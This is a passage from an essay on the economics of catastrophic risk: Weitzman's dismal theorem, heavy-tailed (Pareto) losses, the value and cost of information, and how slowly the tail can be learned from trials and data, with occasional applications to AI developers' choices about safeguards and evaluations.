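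When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict access as soon as it learns of a problem, much as the society in the worked example stops emitting. If harm builds up gradually, the prospect of better evidence may therefore justify serving more customers now. This argument weakens as hospitals or banks come to depend on the service, because withdrawing it would then cause harm too.

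Staged access, the ability to return to an earlier version, and a design that can accept new safeguards after release are protections that make later news easier to act on. In the standing case, the ability to add protection later is worth nothing if no news is coming, because the company would buy now anyway. If news is coming, that ability is worth 3.1 today, the amount the company saves by waiting.

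## What do heavy tails do to the case for acting early?

In the standing case the loss was always 1,000, and its size mattered for timing only because the danger might strike during the wait. A heavy-tailed loss varies in size, and its average may be infinite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that such losses can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even for people who start from a thin-tailed distribution and apply Bayes' rule correctly, a result he called the "dismal theorem". His main example is global warming, but he lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes.

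### From an unknown variance to an infinite expectation

Weitzman's model has two dates, today and a time about two centuries away. We set today's consumption at 1 and write $C$ for future consumption after all damage. Its logarithm, $Y=\ln C$, is 0 if nothing changes and −1 if consumption falls by 63%. With constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$, one more unit of consumption is worth $C^{-\gamma}=e^{-\gamma Y}$, which is large when people are poor. The amount they would give up today for one sure unit in the future is

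$$E[M]=\beta\,E\big[e^{-\gamma Y}\big],$$

where $\beta$ discounts the future. Weitzman uses this price to measure how much future uncertainty should matter today.

Suppose that $Y$ is normal with mean $\mu$, and that everyone knows its standard deviation $s$. Then

$$E\big[e^{-\gamma Y}\big]=e^{-\gamma\mu+\gamma^2s^2/2},$$

which is always finite. With $\gamma=2$, $\mu=0$ and $s=0.5$ it is about 1.65. Disastrous values of $Y$ are possible, but their probability falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises.

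Now suppose that people have to estimate $s$ from $n$ past observations. Before seeing any, they give each value of $s$ a weight proportional to $s^{-k}$, so a higher $k$ means less belief in large values. Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the likelihood of the observations, which depends on their average squared distance from the mean, $\hat s^2$. The predictive distribution, the probabilities for the next outcome, then averages the bell curve over every value that $s$ might have:

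$$f(y)\;\propto\;\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{s}\,e^{-(y-\mu)^2/2s^2}\;s^{-k}\,s^{-n}e^{-n\hat s^2/2s^2}\,ds\;\propto\;\Big(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{n\hat s^2}\Big)^{-(n+k)/2}.$$

This is a Student-t distribution. Its middle looks much like a bell curve, but far from the mean its density falls only as a power of the distance. The tails are heavier because $s$ may be larger than its estimate from the record, which would make extreme outcomes more likely. With ten observations and $k=1$, the chance of a result at least five estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3,700. If $s$ were known, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million.

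The last step is to average $e^{-\gamma Y}$ over this new distribution. If $\gamma=2$, each one-unit fall in $Y$ multiplies the value of extra consumption by 7.4, while the probability density shrinks by a smaller and smaller proportion. With ten observations, $k=1$, $\mu=0$ and $\hat s=0.5$, the product of this value and the density falls until consumption is down to 0.7% of today's level. Below that level the product rises without limit, so the average is infinite. More observations move the turning point to a lower level of consumption, but no finite number of them removes it.

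Weitzman's argument does not depend on the normal distribution. It also covers a uniform distribution, which has no tail when its width is known, as long as people have to infer the width from a finite record.

The tail in Weitzman's model is also heavier than that of any Pareto loss. The chance that the value of an extra unit exceeds $x$ falls only as a power of $\ln x$, so the mean is infinite whatever the power, whereas a Pareto loss has a finite mean when its tail index is above 1.

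### A floor under consumption

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He made it finite by supposing that consumption cannot fall below some disastrous level $D$, and tied that level to the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death. For example, if people will pay $1,000 each to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Weitzman's parameter $\lambda$ is the equivalent rate for the end of civilisation, measured in multiples of consumption per person. With $\gamma$ above 1, it implies a floor of

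$$D=\big[1+(\gamma-1)\lambda\big]^{-1/(\gamma-1)}.$$

By this measure, a human life is worth roughly 100 times annual consumption per person. With $\gamma=2$, the floor is therefore 1% of today's consumption. If civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is 0.1%.

Under the theorem, the price $E[M]$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ does, for any amount of data $n$ and any prior strength $k$. For any fixed $\lambda$, however, the price converges to its true value as $n$ grows. Whether the tail dominates therefore depends on how much people know compared with how much they stand to lose. In the example with ten observations, a floor of 1% cuts the distribution off before the turning point at 0.7%, but a floor of 0.1% does not.

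Nobody has a good estimate of $\lambda$ for a civilisation, and the results are very sensitive to it. Weitzman calculates that with $\lambda=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=2$, society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. The same formula gives 33% if $\lambda$ is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000. The probability is the same in all three cases, so the variation comes entirely from the assumed stakes and does not yet include any uncertainty about the tail.

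He wrote that he did not know how much extra caution the theorem justified, and he did not conclude that society should spend nearly everything it has on preventing climate change. He argued that analysts who cut off the tail of a distribution should have to defend doing so, and that research should shift from central estimates towards the extremes. He also wanted each danger judged separately, based on $n$ and $k$. For asteroids, $n$ is high because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past collisions. For genetically modified crops, he thought $k$ was fairly high because natural selection has already tried countless mutations. For climate change, both are low. He did not apply the test to computer systems, but $n$ is also low for AI because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

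None of this settles when to act, because the model has no option to wait. Weitzman acknowledged that it leaves out the value of waiting and learning.

### The standing case with Pareto losses

We can add a heavy tail to the standing case by replacing the fixed loss of 1,000 with a Pareto-distributed loss that has a minimum of 500. The other numbers stay the same, so waiting costs 1.9 plus 0.005 times the mean loss, compared with 10 for buying now.

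| Tail index | Mean loss | Cost of waiting | Buy now if exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 | 5.65 | 11.0% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 8.2% |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 9.4 | 5.4% |
| 1.3 | 2,167 | 12.7 | 3.7% |
| 1.1 | 5,500 | 29.4 | 1.5% |
| 1, with losses capped at 1 million | 4,300 | 23.4 | 1.9% |
| 1, with losses capped at 1 billion | 7,754 | 40.7 | 1.0% |

With a tail index of 2, the mean loss is 1,000 as before, and the company should wait. With an index of 1.3, waiting costs 12.7, so the company should pay the 10 now. Acting now becomes the better choice when the index falls below about 1.45. The median loss rises only from 707 to 852 as the index falls from 2 to 1.3, so a company that planned around a typical loss would probably miss the reason to act early.

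At an index of 1 the mean is infinite unless something limits the loss. If any loss above a cap $M$ counts as $M$, the mean is

$$500\times\big(1+\ln(M/500)\big),$$

and the company should act now if the cap is above about 4,700. That is less than ten times the smallest possible loss. The company does not need to know whether the cap is a million or a billion, because waiting costs more than 10 either way.

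Weitzman's worry about sensitivity therefore matters less for an all-or-nothing purchase. The right decision may be clear even when the cost of waiting is very uncertain. Conte and Kelly make a similar point about the climate. In DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, a carbon-free economy would cost about 7.4% of world output. If society should pay at least that much to remove the risk, the recommendation is zero emissions, whether the most it should pay is 10% or 100%.

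The last column of the table gives the level of exposure at which the company should stop waiting. A heavier tail lowers this threshold, from 8.2% at an index of 2 to 1.5% at 1.1, and with an infinite mean any exposure is too much. But if nothing can go wrong before the news arrives, waiting costs 2 in every row. A developer that keeps a new model sealed off until its test results come back may therefore be right to put off other protection, however heavy the tail. If customers are already using the model, a heavy tail may be a reason to buy the protection now.

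All of this assumes that protection always works. If it sometimes fails, however early the company buys it, then buying early helps only if the danger would have struck during the wait and the protection would have stopped it. At an index of 1.3, waiting becomes the better choice again if the protection works less than about 75% of the time. If the mean loss is infinite, even a small failure rate gives both choices an infinite expected loss, so comparing averages can't show which is better.

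### How much depends on the assumptions?

Nordhaus (2011) objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions on preferences and the structure of uncertainty.

The condition on uncertainty requires people's initial beliefs about $s$ to leave enough weight on very large values. If that weight falls faster than any power of $s$, the price stays finite. Weitzman had conceded this in a footnote to the original paper, but added that the finite price could still be enormous and would depend on beliefs about extreme values that no one could check against data.

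The condition on preferences is that relative risk aversion stays above some positive number however poor people become. Antony Millner dropped this condition in 2013, in work that Conte and Kelly review. He added a constant $a$ to consumption $C$ in the utility function, which makes the value of an extra unit of consumption $(C+a)^{-\gamma}$. If $a$ is positive, this value is finite even at zero consumption, and the infinity disappears. Millner found that the price, and society's willingness to pay, hardly changed with $a$ once $a$ was above 1.

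How convincing this is depends on $a$. If $a$ equals today's consumption and $\gamma=2$, an extra unit of consumption is worth only four times as much to people with nothing as to people today, which is hard to believe when those people are starving. If $a$ is a tenth of today's consumption, the ratio is 121. Conte and Kelly report that some empirical estimates of $a$ are far above 1, while others are negative. A negative value would make the problem worse than in Weitzman's model, because an extra unit would become infinitely valuable before consumption fell to zero.

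In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) agreed that the value of an extra unit of consumption should become very large as consumption approaches zero, but saw no sense in treating it as infinite. He showed that if this value is capped, a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one.

In his example, warming of $T$ degrees reduces consumption to $1/(1+T)$, and $\gamma$ is 2. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for $T$ with a Pareto-type one with tail index 4/3. Both give roughly a 10% chance of at least 4.5 degrees. With no limit, the expected value of an extra unit is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the heavy-tailed one. The table below applies his formulas to different limits.

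| An extra unit stops gaining value once consumption is down to | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

The thin tail comes out ahead in the first row because it gives moderate warming a higher probability. The chance of at least 2 degrees is 36% under the thin-tailed exponential distribution and 23% under the heavy-tailed one. The heavy tail's extra weight is on outcomes above 4.5 degrees, and with a limit at 17% of today's consumption, most of those outcomes count as equally bad.

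A cap can have the same effect in the standing case. With a tail index of 1 and a cap below about 1,360, the Pareto loss has a lower mean than the fixed loss of 1,000, so the company has less reason to hurry. Pindyck is right that a heavy tail is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify early action, but his result depends on a fairly high floor. The heavy tail matters far more at the floors of 1% and 0.1% that Weitzman considered.

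Defenders of low consumption floors have to argue that damage rises faster than Pindyck's formula allows, because in that formula consumption falls to 1% only after 99 degrees of warming, which is absurd. Costello and colleagues (2010), as summarised by Conte and Kelly, found that willingness to pay stayed at 3% to 5% of consumption whether the maximum possible warming was 20 degrees or 50. But in their model 11 degrees of warming costs only 20% of output, whereas Weitzman thought that 10 to 20 degrees might destroy practically everything. Newbold and Daigneault (2009) found that society should pay about 10% of consumption a year if the floor is 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it is one ten-millionth.

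### What can protection do about the tail?

The theorem gives the value of the first sure unit of future consumption. As Larry Karp pointed out in 2009, that value can be infinite without making it right to spend everything. Suppose that today's consumption is 1 and people can move an amount $x$ of it safely into the future. They then have at least $x$ to live on in the future, so another unit is worth at most $x^{-\gamma}$ there. The same unit is worth $(1-x)^{-\gamma}$ today, which is more than $x^{-\gamma}$ once $x$ exceeds one half, so it is never right to move more than half of today's consumption.

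Most protection is not a safe store of consumption, though. A ban on some emissions lowers the chance of extreme warming, but it does not guarantee anyone food if that warming occurs. According to Conte and Kelly, Horowitz and Lange (2014) found that society should keep some of its consumption for today if the protection delivers enough in bad enough states with high enough probability. As the protection becomes less reliable in those states, society should put more into it, until it gives up all of today's consumption.

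Millner reached a related conclusion for measures that make the tail thinner. A small amount of an effective measure makes total willingness to pay finite, but it stays infinite if the measure is too weak. The effect of protection on the worst outcomes therefore matters as much as the tail index, and it is usually even harder to measure. In AI, a safeguard may stop every ordinary misuse that a developer can test for and still do little about the rare failure that accounts for most of the average loss.

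Nordhaus also objected that if the climate turns out to be extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, temperatures should rise quickly over the next 50 years, and society could then correct its course. In the terms of the standing case, society would learn of the danger before most of the damage occurred.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that a correction may come too late to undo what people have already set in motion. If the concentration of carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped for good, it would still be about 650 a century later and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization. He agreed that "wait and see" is a sensible part of policy for pollutants that leave the air quickly, such as sulphur dioxide. Exposure while waiting has to include harm that becomes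 unavoidable during the wait, even if nobody feels it until much later.

### Weitzman's answer on robustness

In the same article, Weitzman called the infinity a side show and worried instead that the answer remained sensitive to modelling choices with little evidence behind them. He fitted a normal and a Pareto curve to the same two judgements about how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet: an even chance of at least 3 degrees, and a 15% chance of at least 4.5. With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, the chance of at least 10 degrees of warming is 0.1% under the normal curve and 3.2% under the Pareto curve.

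Weitzman made a similar complaint about damage. In the version of DICE he discusses, extending the damage formula to 10 degrees of warming gives a loss of 19% of output. Over two centuries, that is equivalent to output growing by 1.9% a year instead of 2%. Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures. But an analysis of extreme warming needs some formula, and nobody has the data to choose one.

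He also argued that a policymaker who is unsure whether the tail is thin or heavy should not settle halfway between the two recommendations. If two advisers are equally credible and one predicts far larger losses, it is sensible to lean towards that adviser. The standing case supports his argument. Suppose the company gives even odds to tail indexes of 2 and 1.2. The mean losses are 1,000 and 3,000, which average 2,000, so waiting costs 11.9 and the company should buy now. If it averaged the indexes first, it would get 1.6, a waiting cost of 8.6 and the wrong decision.

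A drawback of this reasoning is that whoever proposes the heaviest tail has the most influence, even with little evidence. If the company gives an index of 2 a 90% chance and an index of 1.05 a 10% chance, waiting costs 11.65, so the less likely view determines the decision. Weitzman's argument is sound if the company assigns those odds honestly, but the odds, and the evidence behind them, matter more than they would with thin tails.

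### More than one catastrophe

Weitzman thought that each of the other catastrophes on his list might deserve its own analysis of this kind. Pindyck warned that separate analyses can mislead. Suppose society faces twelve possible catastrophes and would pay 10% of its output to avoid any one of them if it were the only one. It cannot spend 120% of its output, so its willingness to pay for each must fall once it considers them together. But the other dangers also make people poorer on average in the future, which makes avoiding a further loss more valuable. Pindyck expected the budget limit to matter more than this second effect unless there were only a few catastrophes.

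Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that averting every catastrophe that passes its own cost-benefit test can be a mistake, even when society could afford to avert them all. Suppose five dangers each have a 5% chance of ending civilisation, and no two can strike together. Removing one costs 15% of today's consumption. We use Weitzman's utility function with $\gamma=2$ and a floor at 10% of today's consumption, so survivors who consume $C$ have utility $10-1/C$.

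| Dangers removed | Consumption left | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 6.75 |
| 1 | 85% | 80% | 7.06 |
| 2 | 70% | 85% | 7.29 |
| 3 | 55% | 90% | 7.36 |
| 4 | 40% | 95% | 7.13 |
| 5 | 25% | 100% | 6.00 |

If only one of these dangers existed, society should pay up to 31% of its consumption to remove it, so a price of 15% would be worth paying. With all five, the best choice is to remove three. Removing all five is worse than removing none, because each removal leaves people poorer and makes the next 15% harder to give up.

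## What is information worth when losses may be unbounded?

In the last example, removing each of the five dangers cost 15% of consumption, whether or not that danger would ever have struck. Better information might save some of this expense by showing which dangers are real. Even when the possible loss has no upper bound, the value of information about it depends on the question it answers, and the answer to an obvious question can be worth less than the protection itself.

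### Why free information cannot hurt

Suppose someone can choose an act $a$ now, or first make a free observation with possible results $e$. Let $U(a\mid e)$ be the expected utility of the act given the result. Then

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,U(a\mid e)\;\le\;\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a\mid e).$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, because an act's expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities after each result. The right side is the value of seeing the result before choosing. After any result, the best act is at least as good as the one that seemed best beforehand, so every term on the right is at least as large as the matching term on the left. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best after every possible result.

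Philosophers usually credit this theorem to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points out that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, but his note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, was not published until 1990, sixty years after his death.

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell showed that if we can reproduce a weak test by adding random errors to the results of a strong one, the strong test is at least as valuable in every decision. Good's theorem is the special case in which the weak test is pure noise.

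The theorem assumes that the decision-maker has a precise probability for every possibility, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, and that all the expectations are finite. It also assumes that the observation is free, causes no delay or danger, leaves every act available, and does not change the facts that determine how well each act turns out. A developer that tests a safeguard by publishing an attack on it violates this last assumption, because the publication makes attacks more likely.

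*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in such presuppositions. Some can be relaxed. For example, Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light.

### Is the danger real, or which protection works?

We can see how the size of the loss affects the value of information by making the news in the standing case free and immediate. Full protection costs 10 whether we buy it before or after the news, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real.

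If the loss is 50, a company without news does not buy protection, and its expected loss is 5. With perfect news, it buys protection only when the danger is real, at an average cost of 1, so the news is worth 4. If the loss is 100 or more, the company without news should pay 10 for protection, while the company with news still pays 1 on average. The news is then worth 9, however large the loss is.

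The value stops rising at 9 because a company facing a large loss would buy protection even without the news. The news only saves the 10 spent on protection in the 90% of cases where the danger does not exist. This holds even if the expected loss is infinite. It can also hold when protection is imperfect. If protection fails one time in ten and the loss is 1,000, the company faces the same expected loss from failures with or without the news, so the news is again worth 9.

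Now suppose that two protections cost 10 each, only one of them works, and the company can buy only one. If it has to guess which one works, it pays 10 and still has a 5% chance of suffering the loss, because the danger is real 10% of the time and the guess is wrong half the time. If it knows which one works, it pays 10 and is safe.

| Loss if the danger strikes | Worth of knowing whether the danger is real | Worth of knowing which protection works |
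|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 0 |
| 200 | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 50 |
| 1 million | 9 | 50,000 |

Knowing which protection works is worth nothing when the loss is 100 or less, because even a company that knows could not profit from buying protection. For losses of 200 or more, the knowledge is worth 0.05 times the loss, so its value has no upper limit. With the Pareto losses used earlier, which have a minimum of 500, it is worth 50 at a tail index of 2 and 275 at an index of 1.1. The company would therefore be right to pay 100 to find out which protection works if the tail index is 1.1, but it should never pay 100 to find out whether the danger is real.

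This contrast depends on what the company can do without the information. If it could buy both protections for 20, it would be safe without knowing which one works, and knowing would save it only 10. More generally, if some plan removes the whole loss at a known price, no information can be worth more than that price. Heavy tails make information very valuable only when every affordable plan leaves some of the tail risk and the information would help remove it.

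An AI developer may be able to avoid the whole loss by not releasing a model. If so, no test is worth more than the profit the developer would give up by not releasing it, even a test that shows which safeguard works. This limit disappears if the danger does not depend on the developer's own release, for example because a rival is about to release a similar model. Research into which safeguards work could then be worth far more than better evidence that safeguards are needed.

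### When a little information is worth nothing

Few tests are perfect, and a budget may cover only a weak one. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but catches only some real dangers. The table shows what this test is worth to the company that can buy full protection for 10.

| Share of real dangers caught | Loss of 50 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
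| 25% | 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 6.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 8.55 | 4.05 | 0 |
| 100% | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When the loss is 1,000, the company will go without protection only if the chance of danger is below 1%. A clean result from a test that catches half of all dangers lowers the chance from 10% to about 5%, so the company buys protection whatever the result. The test has to catch about 91% of real dangers to be worth anything. When the loss is a million, the test must miss fewer than about one in 11,000 real dangers.

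*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains that when there are only a few possible choices, each is best for a range of beliefs, so a weak test may not move beliefs far enough to change the choice.

One might expect the problem to disappear if the company could adjust its protection by small amounts. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that it may not. Let $t$ be the amount of information, with $t=0$ meaning none, and let $q_t(s\mid\theta)$ be the chance of signal $s$ when the true state is $\theta$. If $a_0$ is the best choice without information, then the marginal value of the first bit of information is

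$$V'(0)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,v(a_0,\theta)\sum_s \frac{\partial q_t(s\mid\theta)}{\partial t}\bigg|_{t=0}=0.$$

The last sum is zero because the signals' probabilities add up to 1 for every $t$, so their changes cancel. The formula leaves out the change in the choice itself because $a_0$ was already optimal, and a small move away from an optimum has no first-order effect. For example, if the loss from choosing the wrong amount of protection grows with the square of the error, news that shifts the estimated danger by one percentage point is worth a hundredth as much as news that shifts it by ten.

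Information that starts out worthless at the margin and later becomes valuable must have increasing returns somewhere in between. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that buyers will therefore not purchase small quantities of information, their demand will jump as the price falls, and people will tend to specialise in producing it. Measuring information in different units doesn't remove the problem if the first bit of it has a positive cost.

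The theorem requires the probabilities of the signals to change smoothly with $t$, and the best choice to change smoothly with them. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition on the information alone that makes the first bit of it worthless whatever the decision-maker's preferences. Chade and Schlee show how the result can fail. Someone indifferent between two choices can benefit from the slightest hint. In the column for a loss of 100, protection costs exactly as much as the expected loss, so even the weakest test is worth something.

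A weak test can also be valuable if it occasionally proves something. In the column for a loss of 50, the company would normally go without protection, so every danger the test catches changes its decision. At a loss of 1,000, the company would normally buy protection, so it needs proof of safety; proof of danger would not change its decision. Suppose another test catches every real danger but also raises an alarm in 90% of harmless cases. A clean result then proves there is no danger, and the test is worth 0.9 however large the loss.

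AI evaluations can prove danger more easily than safety. If a model completes a dangerous task, it clearly has the ability, but if it fails, it might still succeed with better tools or instructions. Spending a little on such tests makes the most sense when the developer would otherwise release the model without the safeguard. A developer that already plans to install the safeguard because the possible loss is huge will learn little that is useful from a few weak tests.

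A small testing budget can still be useful if the buyer can choose how to spend it. Whitmeyer measures information by how far it is expected to move beliefs, and assumes that the buyer picks the most useful test for any given amount of information. Under these assumptions, information never has increasing returns, and even a small amount is always worth something. His proof relies on choosing at random between tests. In the example with a loss of 1,000, a developer that can afford a tenth of the cost of perfect tests for all its models can give a perfect test to one model in ten, chosen at random. This is worth 0.9 per model on average, whereas a test that catches half of the dangers in every model is worth nothing.

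Whitmeyer also shows that if information comes in the least useful form, the first bit of it is almost always worthless. In practice, a decisive test may not be available to a developer at any price. Chade and Schlee note that several well-known models avoid increasing returns because they measure information by the number of independent observations, and a buyer can learn a great deal from the first one. But they also construct a case where each additional observation is worth more than the last, so diminishing returns are not guaranteed.

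### Two plans with infinite expected losses

Good's proof compares two averages, and the comparison is meaningless if both are infinite. *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers, 2002) gives an example with money in envelopes that we can adapt to losses.

A company must choose between plans A and B. The loss under each plan is $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of tosses a fair coin takes to come up heads. The tosses for the two plans are independent. Each possible value of $n$ adds $2^{-n}\times 2^n=1$ to the expected loss, so the expected loss under each plan is infinite, even though there is a 75% chance that the loss is only 2 or 4. The chance of losing at least $x$ falls roughly as $1/x$, which is a tail index of 1.

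Suppose the company can learn the loss under plan A before choosing. That loss will be finite, whatever it is, while the expected loss under plan B will still be infinite, so the company will prefer plan A. If it learns the loss under plan B instead, it will prefer plan B, whatever that loss is. So if a plan that will be better whatever the company learns must already be better now, as seems natural, then each plan is better than the other, which is a contradiction.

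Chalmers concludes that this principle is not generally valid when expectations are infinite. The expected difference between the plans is an infinite sum whose positive terms add up to infinity and whose negative terms add up to minus infinity. Grouping the terms by the loss under either plan makes every group favour that plan. The principle holds when all the expectations are finite and the sums converge however we group them, and Chalmers leaves open how far we can relax these restrictions. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) similarly traces some versions of the original envelope puzzle to an invalid decision rule, and others to formal mistakes or to uncertainty about the unit of measurement.

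Free information can now harm the company. Suppose it has already adopted plan B and can switch to plan A for 1,000. Without information about the losses, it should stay with plan B, because the plans have the same distribution of losses and switching adds 1,000. But once it learns the loss under plan A, it will pay to switch no matter how large that loss is, because any finite loss plus 1,000 is less than plan B's infinite expected loss. A company that foresaw this would pay up to 1,000 to avoid learning the loss.

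The news could still be useful to a company that chose by a different rule. It could decide in advance to take plan A if its loss is 32 or less, and plan B otherwise. Compared with always taking plan A, this lowers the chance of losing more than any given amount from 2 upwards. For example, the chance of losing more than 1,000 falls from 1 in 512 to 1 in 16,384. But a company that maximises expected value will not follow this rule, because if the loss under plan A turns out to be 64, it will prefer that to an infinite expected loss under plan B.

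The theorem holds again if losses are limited. If no loss can exceed $2^{30}$, or about a billion, each plan has an expected loss of 31. The company will switch to plan B if it learns that the loss under plan A is 32 or more. This lowers its expected loss to about 5.9, so the news is worth about 25. As with the two protections, the news helps the company avoid the tail by choosing the right plan, and the news is worth more when the limit is higher.

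It is hard to tell from data whether the infinite case matters in practice. Chen and Wang cite a study of operational losses at banks that estimated a tail index below 1 for six of eight business lines, but only two of the six estimates were significantly below 1. Savage's decision theory, in which Good proved his theorem, avoids infinite expectations because its axioms imply that utility is bounded. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) instead keeps unbounded utility and gives infinite expectations different sizes so that they can be compared.

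### Paying to avoid information

The theorem can fail even when losses are bounded if its other assumptions don't hold. In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld described how someone might rationally pay not to see the result of a free experiment. Their case depends on probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive, so the chance of a countably infinite set of outcomes can be larger than the sum of the chances of its members.

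For example, someone might regard every whole number as equally likely to be the size of a loss. Each number then has probability zero, although together they have probability 1. Suppose two separate dangers both have losses of this kind, and this person is offered a small bet on which loss is larger. At first, they have no reason to favour either. Once they learn that the first loss is 5 million, they become certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many whole numbers are 5 million or less. Any other figure would have made them just as certain. They would then risk 1,000 to win 1 on the second loss, and if they foresaw this, they would have a reason to avoid learning the size of the first.

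The simplest reply is to require countable additivity, as ordinary probability theory does. The Pareto and St Petersburg distributions both satisfy it, so a heavy tail alone does not create this problem. But some common statistical shortcuts come close to breaking the requirement. For example, Weitzman's initial weights on the standard deviation, proportional to $s^{-k}$, add up to infinity and become a proper distribution only after some observations.

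People may also want to avoid information when they cannot settle on precise probabilities. Suppose a company will lose 100 without protection, and a safeguard that costs 40 has a known 50% chance of preventing the loss. Buying the safeguard reduces the expected cost from 100 to 90. An anonymous reviewer offers to say whether the safeguard works, but the company has no idea how often the reviewer is right. After either verdict, the chance that the safeguard works could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the company judges each choice by its worst possible expected cost, it would buy the safeguard before hearing the verdict, but not after either one. It would therefore pay up to 10 to avoid hearing the verdict.

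Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under plausible decision rules. How serious this is depends on how people handle a series of decisions. They prefer rules that allow someone to avoid free evidence over rules that require someone to avoid it.

The company can also choose a complete plan before the evidence arrives. If it decides to buy the safeguard whatever the reviewer says, the free review does no harm. Whitmeyer models a cautious decision-maker this way, judging the whole plan, with an action for every signal, against the worst initial probabilities. But this works only if the company keeps to its plan, and after the review, under its own rule, it will prefer not to buy. A developer with imprecise beliefs therefore has a reason to commit, before it runs an evaluation, to what it will do after each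 result.

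## How quickly can anyone learn how bad the tail is?

If the losses that matter are rare, most evaluation results will hardly change a developer's beliefs about them. Slow learning also means a longer wait, and so more exposure to those losses. The speed of learning depends largely on whether people have to see disasters to learn about them.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a safeguard fails with an unknown chance each time someone attacks it, and it has survived $n$ independent attacks. If the chance of failure were $p$, such a clean run would have probability $(1-p)^n$. Once this probability is below 1%, we can say with 99% confidence that the true chance is lower than $p$. This takes about

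$$n\approx\frac{\ln 100}{p}\approx\frac{4.6}{p}$$

trials. Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in 100 attacks takes about 460 clean trials, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 46,000. If one of the trials is a failure, the second number rises to about 66,000. Lower confidence helps only a little. At 95%, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, gives 2,995 clean trials for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with about 4,600 at 99%.

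The number of trials needed to justify skipping a protection grows in proportion to the possible loss. A company that can pay 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1,000 should skip the protection only if the chance of the loss is below 1%. For a possible loss of a million, at the same price, the chance must be below 1 in 100,000, which takes 460,000 trials without a failure to establish. The trials must also resemble real use. Attackers look for inputs that the developer did not think of, so thousands of similar tests may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

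The absence of accidents is even weaker evidence. In the standing case, a real danger has a 5% chance of striking during the wait. If the company learns only whether it strikes, one wait without a strike lowers the chance that the danger is real from 10% to 9.5%, and ten lower it to 6.2%. Getting it below 1% would take 47.

### Learning from the sizes of losses

Once losses happen, their sizes help to show how heavy the tail is. The usual estimate of the tail index, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975, uses only the $k$ losses above some high threshold $u$:

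$$\hat\alpha=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(L_i/u)},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Suppose the true tail index is 1.2. The mean becomes infinite at an index of 1, and a 95% interval centered on 1.2 excludes 1 only if the standard error is about 0.1 or less. This takes about 140 tail losses. But the estimate is as likely to fall below 1.2 as above it, so 140 tail losses give only about a 50% chance of ruling out 1. A 90% chance takes more than 300. If only the largest tenth of losses follow a power law, getting 140 tail losses requires 1,400 losses in all.

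Averages converge even more slowly. When the tail index $\alpha$ is above 2, quadrupling the data halves the typical error of an average. When $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, which is much slower when $\alpha$ is near 1.

| Tail index | Tail losses needed to tell it from 1 | Data needed to halve the error of the average |
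|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 35 | 8 times as much |
| 1.2 | about 140 | 64 times as much |
| 1.1 | about 460 | 2,048 times as much |

The average of recorded losses converges slowly to the true mean because much of that mean comes from losses too rare to appear in most records. With Pareto losses and an index of 1.2, the largest 1 in 1,000 losses account for 32% of the mean, and the largest 1 in a million account for 10%. If a company has only a few hundred losses on file, their average will usually be below the true mean.

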